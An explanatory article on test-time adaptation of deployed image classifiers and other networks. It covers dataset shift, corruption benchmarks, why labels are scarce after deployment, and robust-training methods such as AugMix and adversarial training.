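# Adapting deployed neural networks to changed conditions without labelled data

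## How noise and changed conditions degrade a deployed network

Neural networks often lose accuracy in use because the data they receive differ from their training data. For example, dust may settle on a camera lens, or a hospital may replace its scanner. Test-time adaptation methods try to recover the lost accuracy by adjusting a network while it runs, using only the incoming data, without labels. Research on these methods began in earnest around 2020, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) reviewed more than 400 papers.

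Much of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier assigns an input x, such as a photograph, to one class y from a fixed list. In a neural network, successive layers of arithmetic turn the pixels into features (numbers that depend on patterns such as edges or fur), and a last layer turns the features into one probability per class. The prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the layers, until the predictions agree with the labels people gave to a large set of examples. Those examples come from particular cameras, places and months. Their probability distribution p(x, y) is the training distribution, and the trained network at deployment is the source model.

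Developers usually measure a network's accuracy on a test set held out from the labelled examples. This estimates how often the network will be right on new examples from the same distribution. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that clinical data often come from a different distribution. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which did worse on external data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators for semi-supervised breast cancer patch classification*, one classifier's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.74 at a hospital whose images were not used in training. The result at that hospital comes from 22 patients, and the scanner, staining and annotation rules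 all changed together, so it cannot show which change caused the drop.

### Kinds of shift

Dataset shift is any difference in distribution between the training data and the data a network meets in use. A new scanner is a common cause. In *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, a network for grading tissue slides had an F1 score of 0.71 on moderately abnormal cells with one make of scanner and 0.39 with another (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms). The harm depends on the network as well as the scanner. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology* compared scans of the same 112 tumour cases from three machines. Classifiers built on four image models lost noticeable accuracy when tested on a different scanner from the one used for training, but those built on two others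 did not.

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and the named kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input p(y|x) does not. For example, a dusty lens makes the street look hazy but does not change which objects are pedestrians. According to *TiledSoilingNet* (2020), mud and dust on cars' outside cameras severely degrade the software that interprets their images. A soiling detector can address this without changing the network by triggering a cleaning system. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) compares methods for marking the soiled parts of an image.

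Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define label shift as a change in the proportions of the classes, p(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays constant. Their motivation is medical. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more common while its symptoms stay the same. The same happens at a camera trap, a motion-triggered camera for wildlife, when the mix of species changes with the season. Suppose that in summer 80% of the animals are deer and 20% are boar, and that a dark, blurred shape fits either equally well. The probability that the shape is a deer is then 0.8. If the proportions reverse in winter, the probability falls to 0.2, but a network trained on summer images will still answer "deer".

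The relation between input and label, p(y|x), can also change, which is usually called concept shift. If an agency lowers the threshold at which an air-quality reading counts as "poor", a reading that was correctly labelled "fair" last year can now be correctly labelled "poor", even if the sensor and the air have not changed. Castro and colleagues give the example of hospitals that apply slightly different grading scales. They see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about what changed, and suggest that someone may have to relabel part of the data.

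Real deployments mix these kinds of shift. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes camera traps that differ in light, camera angle and vegetation, and also in how often each animal appears. Class proportions also change over time at a single camera. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) introduces a measure of this change between intervals and describes it as entangled with severe imbalance, with two classes accounting for about 71% of the images at an average camera. The distinction between kinds of shift still matters because most test-time adaptation methods, as Xiao and Snoek observe, address covariate shift, so a method that works on images from a dusty lens may not help when a category is redefined.

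### Batch normalisation

A person looks through light haze without much trouble. Part of the reason why a network may not lies in a component called batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed as a way to speed up training. It works on one channel at a time, a channel being the set of responses that one learned filter gives across the image. Each response x goes through two steps:

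x' = (x − μ)/σ

x'' = γx' + β

The first step standardises the response by subtracting the channel's mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ. These are the normalisation statistics. In practice, a tiny constant added to the variance prevents division by zero. The second step multiplies the result by γ and adds β. The network learns these scale and shift parameters, which let it undo the standardisation where that is useful.

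During training, the layer computes μ and σ from each batch, a small group of images processed together. Ioffe and Szegedy did not want the output for one image to depend on the other images in its batch once the network was in use, so they replaced the batch values with averages over the training data. All four quantities are therefore constant after training. μ and σ summarise the training data, while γ and β are ordinary learned parameters.

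Constants of this kind go out of date when conditions change. For example, a channel might have μ = 10, σ = 2, γ = 1.5 and β = 0.5. A response of 12, one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 1 after the first step and 2 after the second. If dust then weakens the channel's responses until they average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the pattern that used to produce 12 produces 7. With the old statistics, 7 becomes −1.5 and then −1.75. In many networks the next operation sets negative values to zero, so the response to the pattern is lost. With the current statistics, μ = 6 and σ = 1, 7 becomes 1 and then 2, as 12 did before. Several adaptation methods start from this correction to the statistics.

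Stale batch-normalisation statistics cannot fully explain the degradation, because it also occurs in a network without batch normalisation. *CAMA* (2026) includes experiments on such a network, a version of CLIP, which matches images with text. As Gaussian noise on the images grew stronger, their features became more alike and the predictions concentrated on one class.

### Prediction entropy and pseudo-labels

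Without labels, an adaptation method needs some other quantity to improve. A common choice is prediction entropy, which measures how widely a network spreads its probabilities over the classes. For class probabilities p₁, p₂, … it is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where the sum runs over all classes c. With natural logarithms and three classes, H lies between 0, when one class has all the probability, and log 3 ≈ 1.10, when the classes are level.

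A confident prediction of (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) has an entropy of 0.049 + 0.105 + 0.078 ≈ 0.23. An uncertain one of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has an entropy of 0.367 + 0.367 + 0.347 ≈ 1.08, close to the maximum. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so the confident prediction has an entropy of 0.23 whether the first class is right or wrong, and a method that lowers entropy makes the network more confident in either case. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known adaptation method based on entropy.

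A pseudo-label is a network's own prediction, used as if it were the correct label. The method takes the most probable class and trains on it in the ordinary way. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, write the objective as a weighted penalty for the distance between the pseudo-label and the current probabilities. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the chosen class, which is −log 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for the confident prediction above and −log 0.40 ≈ 0.92 for the uncertain one. The penalty is weighted because some pseudo-labels will be wrong. A common scheme drops every prediction below a confidence threshold, which helps only if confident predictions are more likely to be correct. If they are not, training on pseudo-labels can entrench the network's mistakes, as Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in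 *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*.

### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Testing a remedy requires shifted images whose labels are known. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, obtained them by damaging images that already had labels. CIFAR-10 consists of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which serve as the test set here. To these standard test images Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 artificial corruptions in four groups:

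- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies of the test set, or 750,000 images for CIFAR-10-C and 3.75 million for ImageNet-C. Every image keeps its original label. Gaussian noise, for example, represents the effect of poor light, and impulse noise represents bit errors. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026), the average accuracy of a network without adaptation fell from 86.90% at severity 1 of CIFAR-10-C to 56.49% at severity 5.

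Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because doing so would make a network look more robust than it is. They supplied four more for tuning, which is why some later papers count 19. One of the four, spatter, imitates rain or mud on a lens, so the standard set lacks the corruption most like a dirty lens.

Papers on adaptation often report results only at severity 5, the highest level, and *WISE-ATTA* (2026) does so for ImageNet-C. The experiments in *SwordBench* (2026) leave severity 5 out because the damage often hides the object. The label stays the same in such cases, but the image may not contain enough information to identify the object, so some errors at this level cannot be corrected by any method.

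The way these benchmarks are built also limits what they cover. Only the pixels change, so class proportions and definitions stay the same, and neither label shift nor concept shift occurs. The corruptions are also added after the photograph is taken. To study what happens earlier, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 images on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the lamps on or off and with different settings for sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. They collected 202,000 pictures, some of which had lost the features needed to recognise the object. The benchmarks also leave out scene geometry: ImageNet-C treats a picture as a flat surface, as *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) points out, whereas real fog thickens with distance. CIFAR-10-C is limited further by its tiny images. An earlier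 version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reports that results at 32 by 32 pixels do not predict robustness on larger images.

Some evidence supports the benchmarks. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares networks that label every pixel of a street scene. It finds a very strong correlation between their average performance on artificial corruptions and their performance on ACDC, a set of photographs taken in real adverse conditions. However, *Failure or Drift?* (2026) cites the same paper for mismatches on particular corruptions. The benchmarks therefore look serviceable for ranking methods, but they are a poor guide to how much accuracy one camera will lose to one kind of dirt.

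### What each form of adaptation needs

Several established procedures change a network to suit new conditions, and Wang and colleagues sort them by the data they require.

| Setting | Data from the training distribution | Data from the new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None | Inputs with labels |
| Domain adaptation | Inputs with labels | Inputs without labels, during training |
| Test-time training | Inputs with labels, for the main task and an auxiliary task | Inputs without labels, during use |
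| Fully test-time adaptation | None | Inputs without labels, during use |

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on labelled examples from the new conditions. Domain adaptation doesn't need those labels, but it trains on old and new data together, so it requires the original training set and new inputs collected in advance. Test-time training first trains the network on both its main task and a second task that needs no human labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. The network then continues training on the second task with the inputs it receives in use. Fully test-time adaptation needs only the source model and the incoming inputs, so it suits a network supplied without its training data, whether because the data are private or too large to send. From here on, "test-time adaptation" without a qualifier means this last setting.

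Adapting a network without its original training data can work less well than adapting with it. When Wang and colleagues moved a network from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, a hard shift, the unadapted network misclassified 71.3% of the images. Their method raised the error to 79.8%, while a domain adaptation method with access to the original training data lowered it to 38.7%.

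Labels from the new conditions would help most directly, but they are often scarce or absent after deployment. There are three main approaches to this problem. Robust training exposes the network to enough variation before deployment that later shifts do it little harm. Test-time adaptation leaves training unchanged and adjusts the deployed network, or its outputs, to the unlabelled inputs. The third approach keeps the source model fixed while it runs and collects a few labels from the new conditions. Operators can use these labels to check the model's accuracy and, if it has fallen too far, fine-tune the model before putting it back into use. Active adaptation, of which *WISE-ATTA* is an example, combines elements of the last two approaches. The network adapts as it runs, and the method may select a small part of the inputs for labelling.

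## Why labels are often missing after deployment

Test-time adaptation assumes that nobody supplies the correct labels for a network's inputs once it is in use. *Benchmarking Test-Time Unsupervised Deep Neural Network Adaptation on Edge Devices* (Bhardwaj, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for this. Devices may work in remote places without human intervention, and annotation may cost too much. Its examples are drones that recognise human actions, instruments that analyse minerals by laser on other planets, and medical scanners. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (Corrales and Ríos Insua, 2026) formalises this assumption with a model that receives a sequence of inputs and never observes their labels. However, in many deployments people can label some of the data at a price or after a delay.

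### Remote devices

In laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy, a laser pulse turns a speck of a sample into glowing plasma, and the spectrum of the light shows which elements the sample contains. Bhardwaj and Gokhale (2021), in *Semi-supervised on-device neural network adaptation*, trained a small network to sort such spectra into 12 mineral classes. They argue that the network has to adapt without labels because the instruments often work far from people. Their experiment used an existing dataset of 138 soil samples from a laboratory chamber on Earth.

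Labelled measurements do exist on Mars. The Perseverance rover's SuperCam instrument uses the laser technique, and the rover carries 36 calibration targets for it on its deck. *SuperCam Calibration Targets* (Manrique, Lopez-Reyes and colleagues, 2020) lists several purposes for them, including tracking drift as parts age and dust settles, and providing a "ground truth" for quantitative analysis, above all of the laser spectra. The mission team analyses the targets regularly, according to *Radiation-induced alteration of apatite on the surface of Mars*. A known sample gives a labelled spectrum with nobody on site. But the targets are few and all sit about 1.56 m from the instrument, while most rocks of interest are at least 2 m away. The team planned to calibrate with more than 400 further samples in laboratories on Earth.

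For satellites, the main obstacle to getting labels is the radio link. *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* (2025) describes the limited capacity for sending data to the ground as one of the biggest challenges for very small satellites. Operators can rent more ground stations, but that undermines the low cost that makes such satellites attractive. Contact with each station is also brief, according to *Label Less, Learn More* (2026), which proposes a way to choose which images to label.

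A weak data link also limits which labels people can produce, since annotators on the ground see only the images that arrive. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026) simulates a satellite whose network ranks images of a disaster area to set the order in which they are sent. The network was trained on earlier disasters and then applied to images of a fire it had not seen. If it wrongly ranks images of damaged buildings as unimportant, the images that would expose the mistake may never reach an annotator. One policy in the comparison reserves a fixed share of each transmission for images chosen without the network, so some of the wrongly ranked images still get through.

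Operators can also send labels up to the satellite. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small satellite that learned to find the Moon in thermal images. The team labelled 40 of the satellite's images on the ground and uploaded the labels on 30 July 2025. On 8 August the satellite trained its network on them in about 13 minutes. The score for overlap between predicted and correct outlines, where 1 is perfect, rose above 0.9. The labels took up 172 KB, whereas a new set of network parameters would have taken 6.5 MB, about 38 times as much. The nine-day gap between upload and training probably reflects the experiment's schedule more than any physical limit. Even so, Lupu and colleagues consider labels impractical to obtain in many space applications and too restrictive for more complex tasks.

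The drone example is weaker, because drones often fly close to people. NEC-Drone, a drone dataset for action recognition, consists of indoor videos. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Video Transformers in Action Recognition* (2022) includes a supervised model in its comparisons on this dataset, so the labels exist and the experimenters withhold them from the other methods. Agriculture is a better example. *Unsupervised domain adaptation and super resolution on drone images* (2022) estimates the dry weight of pasture plants, which is practical to label only in photographs taken at ground level. Annotators cannot read a dry weight off an aerial picture, so adding more of them would not help.

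### The cost of annotation

Suppose a device takes 10,000 images a day and a person needs 10 seconds to label each one. The day's images then take

10,000 × 10 s = 100,000 s ≈ 28 hours

of annotation. That is full-time work for three or four people. One person working eight hours would label 2,880 images, and the backlog would grow by 7,120 a day. A random 1% of the images, however, would take only 17 minutes.

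Some wildlife projects collect so many images that labelling them all would take years. *Developing custom computer vision models with Njobvu‐AI* reports that cameras in one reserve in Malawi took over 5.6 million images between 2018 and 2023. At 10 seconds per image, labelling them would take about 15,600 hours, or nearly eight years of full-time work. The team labelled images from the earlier part of the period and selected 33,664 of them for training, or 0.6% of the total. Much of the labelling effort can also go into images of the same species. In a project in North Carolina, 56% of 2.2 million wildlife images showed white-tailed deer, according to *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026).

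Smaller projects can label every image. A mid-sized British deployment produces tens of thousands of images a month, according to *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026). Labelling 30,000 images at 10 seconds each takes 83 hours, about half of one person's working month. Some ecologists do this. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a review of AI for wildlife cameras, excluded 82 of the 637 records it found because people had examined every image by hand.

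The figure of 10 seconds is only an assumption, and the skill needed for labelling can matter as much as the time. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) gives rough prices for underwater images: $100–500 an hour for a marine biologist, $20,000–50,000 a day for a research ship, and $500,000–2 million in total for 10,000 labelled images. At 10 seconds an image, the biologist would cost between $2,800 and $13,900, less than 3% of even the lowest total. Unless each image takes many minutes to label, most of the money goes on ships and equipment. The operator of a vehicle that is already at sea collecting images has already paid much of that expense. Communication may be the harder problem, because updating the model on an underwater device means recovering the device or using a slow acoustic link.

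### Delay, privacy and deadlines

Some labels arrive after the shift has passed. Their usefulness depends on how long the delay is compared with the shift. Labels that take nine days are too late for fog that lifts by noon but can still help with a permanently scratched lens. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* describes manual review of wildlife images as slow relative to the decisions that managers have to make. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* stresses that even a fixed camera's images keep changing with the seasons, the habitat and the movements of animals. If annotators finish labelling the autumn images in January, their labels come too late for the autumn predictions and may suit winter poorly, but they could improve the model for the following autumn.

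Privacy rules and contracts can stop data from leaving a device or an organisation, but they often only limit who may label the data. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* reports that many wildlife projects kept annotation in-house, which preserved their control over sensitive data, and that small expert teams labelled hundreds of thousands or even millions of images. Similarly, a hospital that may not send scans to a software supplier can still ask its own radiologists to label them, though the supplier then has no labels from that hospital. Labels are missing altogether only where the data have to stay on a device and nobody with access to the device can label them.

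Deadlines can rule out labelling even when an expert is present. If a camera records 30 frames a second and a person needs 10 seconds to label one, 300 new frames arrive before the label is ready. Bhardwaj and colleagues add that tight deadlines, or a lack of connection in places such as military zones, can also prevent a device from sending data to a cloud service for adaptation.

Deadlines can leave a network without labels even in hospitals, which employ people who could supply them. For example, a network may have to outline an organ on the first scan it receives from a new machine. *Test-Time Adaptable Neural Networks for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) presents a method that adapts to each scan separately, without labels or other scans from the new machine. *Adaptive wavelet‐VNet for single‐sample test time adaptation in medical image segmentation* notes that a clinic may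 not have a whole set of test images when it needs an answer.

Lighting and instruments can change during surgery, so images collected beforehand may no longer match the scene. *Test-time adaptation for surgical instrument segmentation under visual degradations* raises this as a problem for conventional domain adaptation. Surgeons cannot stop to outline their instruments on a video, so labels are not available before the prediction is needed, although someone could add them after the operation. The same holds for aerial wildlife surveys. Wang, Yu and colleagues observe in *Unsupervised Selective Labeling for Semi‐Supervised Aerial Imagery Recognition* that imagery accumulates faster than people can annotate it if they need results soon after the flight.

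### No labels, late labels and few labels

The causes of label scarcity lead to different situations, and the remedies differ accordingly.

| Labels available | Example | What operators can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | A network has to outline an organ on one new scan at once | Train robustly beforehand, or adapt to the unlabelled input |
| Late | Annotators label a season's wildlife images months afterwards | Measure past accuracy, and retrain for when similar conditions return |
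| Few | A team labels 40 images of the Moon for a satellite | Check current accuracy, fine-tune the model, or use active adaptation |

A deployment can move between these situations. A hospital has no labels for a new scanner at first, but may have a few within a week. Labels can also be few and late, as they were on the Moon-tracking satellite.

Lupu and colleagues chose their 40 labelled images to represent different phases of the Moon and to include overexposed pictures. This variety is useful for training, but a random sample would give a better estimate of how often the network is right in ordinary use, because hand-picked images may be harder than those the satellite usually takes.

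In experiments, labels are often missing because researchers withhold them. *Orbit-AWARE*, for example, used labels to set up and score its simulation but hid them from every policy that a real satellite could run, making them available only to an idealised policy used for comparison. This is a fair test of how a method performs without labels, but it is not evidence that an operator could not obtain any.

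### Tasks that supply their own labels

In some tasks, the correct answer becomes known without an annotator. When a model forecasts electricity demand, for example, the actual demand can be measured later. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that use these revealed values to correct a fixed forecasting model. Researchers call this test-time adaptation, although the methods learn from late labels and not from unlabelled inputs alone.

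The wait can be long when each forecast covers many steps. Suppose that a model issues one forecast an hour, that each covers the next H hours, and that the method groups B consecutive forecasts into a batch. If t is the hour before the first predicted value, the last true value for the batch arrives at hour

t + B + H − 1

Wang, Xu and colleagues call a batch "matured" once all its true values are known. With B = 24 and H = 96, that happens 119 hours after t, or almost five days.

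Some methods start sooner and train on the first few values of a batch as they appear. But these values also become inputs to later forecasts. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the two uses on the hours the forecasts shared, and found that correcting the first forecast in a batch with the revealed values generally gave a larger error than making the last forecast with those values among its inputs. They recommend adapting only on matured batches. Early, partial labels may therefore add little that the model would not get from its next inputs.

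A rover can measure how much its wheels slip. Endo, Taniai and Ishigami (2024), in *Deep Probabilistic Traversability with Test-time Adaptation for Uncertainty-aware Planetary Rover Navigation*, define the slip of a rover that moves no faster than its commanded speed as

s = (u_ref − u)/u_ref

where u_ref is the commanded speed and u the actual speed. A rover that should move at 10 cm/s but manages 6 cm/s has a slip of 0.4, and at a slip of 1 it is stuck. Their network predicts the slip from the colour and slope of the ground ahead. After each move the rover compares the prediction with the measured slip, adjusts a small set of added scale and shift parameters, and plans its route again. They tested the method only in simulated terrain.

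These labels cover only the ground the rover has already crossed, and the ones that matter most are dangerous to collect. The network can learn a lot about loose sand from a slip near 1, but the rover has to be in the sand to measure it. NASA's Opportunity spent more than six weeks trapped in a Martian dune. *Explore Where It Matters* (Levy, Bouton and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on a real 75 kg rover, with a model that predicts the rover's next sensor readings and learns from the actual ones. The rover at first got stuck on a slope of imitation Martian soil, then learned to climb it within three to five trials. A rover on Mars might not get a second trial. The Spirit rover's mission ended when it became permanently stuck in weak soil.

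Depth estimation, in which a network predicts the distance to every point in a picture, can use geometry. In *Rapid Network Adaptation*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2023) obtained approximate distances for fewer than 0.2% of the pixels by structure from motion, which matches points across several pictures of a scene and works out their positions. A small second network, the controller, uses these distances and the main network's prediction to output scale and shift parameters that adjust the main network's features. The main network's original parameters stay fixed. A laser range sensor could also supply such distances, but Yeo and colleagues only simulated one, by revealing the correct distance at a few pixels.

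Given distances from this simulated sensor for 0.05% of the pixels, the method reduced the average depth error on corrupted indoor images from 5.74 to 1.68 (in the paper's scaled units). Tent, an entropy-based method that uses no distances, reduced it only to 5.51. Most of the gain came from the extra measurements, since a network that filled in the gaps between the known distances without using the image had an error of 1.72. On another set of corrupted images, with distances from structure from motion, this simpler network had a slightly lower error than the adapted one (4.19 against 4.26). The image helped more when the shift was to a different dataset, where the simpler network had an error of 2.35 and the adapted one 1.77.

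Classification has no comparable source of answers. Yeo and colleagues tried giving the controller a coarse label, such as a broad group of animals instead of the exact species. When they derived 45 such groups from the correct labels, the average error on ImageNet-C fell from 61.7% to 41.2%. But these labels require someone who knows roughly what the picture shows. When the researchers instead derived coarse labels automatically from similar training images, the error was 54.9%, worse than the 46.2% that Tent achieved without coarse labels.

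The tasks with usable substitutes for labels predict physical quantities, such as demand, slip or distance, that a device can measure later or by other means. Species, human actions and tissue types are categories that people assign, and a camera rarely receives independent confirmation of them. Mineral classes lie in between, because an instrument's predictions can be checked on known samples but not on a new rock. The assumption that labels are missing therefore fits image classification, the field's main task, better than it fits deployed networks in general.

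### Why the training data may also be missing

Labelled data from the original conditions could partly make up for missing labels from the new ones, as in domain adaptation, but privacy, contracts or the size of the dataset may keep it off the device. *Test-time adaptation for surgical instrument segmentation under visual degradations* considers cases where developers can no longer access the original images, and *Source-Free Domain Adaptation Framework for Rotary Machine Fault Diagnosis* assumes the same for recordings from industrial machines.

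Size is a greater obstacle for some datasets than for others. The CIFAR-10 training images take up about 154 MB as raw pixels, while the 1.2 million ImageNet training images would take up 120 GB at 100 KB each. The network on the Moon-tracking satellite took up only 6.5 MB, but the satellite also carried a 1 TB drive, so storage is not always the limit.

Bhardwaj and Gokhale's laser system keeps its labelled training spectra on the device and retrains on them together with the latest 50 or 100 unlabelled spectra. The training rewards features that identify the mineral but do not reveal whether a spectrum is old or new. Each spectrum has 40,002 values, which the system compresses to 100. At four bytes per value, this reduces the storage for 18,000 spectra from nearly 3 GB to about 7 MB.

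With 20,000 stored spectra and 100 recent ones, adaptation raised average accuracy from 88.2% to 89.3%. With only 4,000 spectra for both initial training and storage, the adapted network did worse than the unadapted one. Accuracy was also lower when the researchers trained on 18,000 spectra but stored only some of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite this system as an example of adaptation without new labels, but consider full retraining on the original data unsuitable for fast adaptation. They measured the resources used by two methods that need only the source model and the incoming images.

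## The case for robust training before deployment

Robust training aims to produce a network that already tolerates changed conditions, so that the device does not need to adapt without labels. The main argument for it is that the work happens where labels and computing power are plentiful. A developer who blurs a training photograph of a deer can keep the label "deer", whereas a wildlife camera with a dirty lens has only the blurred picture. Developers can also test the finished network on thousands of labelled images and then deploy it unchanged. Its accuracy may still fall when conditions change, but its parameters stay fixed, so a run of unusual images cannot damage it, and an engineer can reproduce any error by running the same image through a copy.

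### AugMix

If developers know which corruption to expect, they can add it to the training images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), a network trained only on sharp images classified about 20% of strongly blurred images correctly. When blurred images made up 10 to 20% of the training set, accuracy rose above 80%. As their share grew further, accuracy on sharp images fell.

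Developers cannot list every corruption in advance, however, and networks tend to memorise the particular distortions they meet in training. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to prevent this with random variety. Their method alters each training image in three steps:

1. Apply one to three random operations in sequence, such as a rotation, a sideways shift or a reduction in the number of colour levels. Do this three times, starting from the original image each time.
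2. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend the average with the original image in a random proportion.

If x is the original image, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the results of the first step, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights, and m is the share of the original, the new image is

x_augmix = m x + (1 − m)(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

For example, suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in the original and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 in the three altered images. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.37. If m = 0.6, the final brightness is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.37 ≈ 0.63. A long series of operations can make an image unrecognisable, but mixing in the original keeps the object visible while still producing a great variety of images.

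AugMix makes two such versions of each image and penalises the network if its predictions for them differ from each other or from its prediction for the original. The training objective is

L(p, y) + λ JS(p; p₁; p₂)

where L is the ordinary penalty for a wrong prediction, y is the label, p contains the class probabilities for the original image, p₁ and p₂ contain those for the altered versions, and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compute it, the method averages the three sets of probabilities, measures how far each set is from the average, and takes the mean of these three distances:

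JS = ⅓ (KL[p‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M]), with M = (p + p₁ + p₂)/3

KL[p‖M], the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of p_c log(p_c/M_c) over the classes c. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities, p and M, are equal. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "deer" a probability of 0.9 for the original image and 0.8 and 0.4 for the altered versions. The average probability of "deer", which is its value in M, is 0.7, and the mean of the three KL divergences from M is about 0.11. If all three probabilities were the same, that mean would be zero.

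Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the benchmark, such as noise, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. Even so, a Wide ResNet's average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 26.9% to 11.2%. Random operations alone reduced it to 17.0%, or to 14.7% with the consistency penalty. Mixing without the penalty gave 13.1%, so both mixing and the penalty contributed. Error on clean images did not rise (5.2% before, 4.9% after).

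The gain on ImageNet-C was smaller. AugMix lowered the mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated this score by dividing a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averaging the results, so a score of 100 means as many errors as AlexNet.

AugMix also works for networks small enough for remote devices. Bhardwaj and colleagues used it for all three of the main networks they measured, including a 9 MB Wide ResNet. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) describes another simple method, which varies the blur of the training images on a schedule and takes three extra lines of code.

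### Adversarial training

AugMix alters images at random. Adversarial training instead looks for the small change that harms the network most, and trains on the result. Researchers developed it as a defence against attackers who alter images to mislead a network. The method solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, ℓ for its loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), δ for the change to the image and ε for the largest change allowed. E is the average over training examples. The inner part finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images.

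Finding the worst change exactly is too slow, so Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) mostly used a single-step approximation in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. They calculated how the loss depends on each pixel, then moved the pixels in the direction that raised the loss, as far as ε allowed. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

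Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images when the limit on how much each pixel value can change is smaller than usual. Many researchers had concluded that adversarial training does little for corruptions. In the AugMix experiments, it reduced the Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C only from 26.9% to 26.2%, and raised its error on clean images from 5.2% to 17.1%. When Kireev and colleagues used a standard limit of 8 of the 255 brightness steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 73.8%, slightly below that of ordinary training. With a limit of one step, it was 82.7%. A large limit lowers accuracy on clean images so much that accuracy on corrupted ones falls too.

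Such tiny changes help, which is surprising because real corruptions change an image far more. The best limit on pixel distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) was 0.1, while most of the benchmark's corruptions move an image by 1 to 13. Kireev and colleagues suggest that increasing the distance from an image to the nearest errors also increases the average distance to errors.

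An image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values, so random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 nearly always moves it by a distance of about 0.05 × √3072 ≈ 2.8. A network trained only on images with this noise adjusts to that one strength and does worse on both weaker and stronger noise. Adversarial training did not have this problem, but it reduced accuracy on fog and low contrast, which matters for a camera used outdoors.

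#### Why a perceptual distance suits corruptions better

The limit ε depends on how one measures the size of a change, and pixel distance is a poor guide to how many errors a corruption causes. At the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C, brightening moves an image by a pixel distance of 12.95 on average and fog by 10.20, yet fog causes many more errors. Elastic distortion moves images less as it becomes more severe, from 7.37 at severity 1 to 4.76 at severity 5. Shifting the whole picture slightly can also change many pixel values without changing what a person sees.

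Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a trained network computes from the two images:

d(x, x')² = Σ α_l ‖φ_l(x) − φ_l(x')‖²

The sum runs over the network's layers, φ_l(x) contains the features in layer l, and the weights α_l come from people's judgements of which images look alike. By this measure, fog at the highest severity moves an image by 0.332 and brightening by 0.132, which matches the harm they do better than pixel distance does. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS tracked a network's errors better than pixel distance did for blur, weather and digital corruptions, but not for noise.

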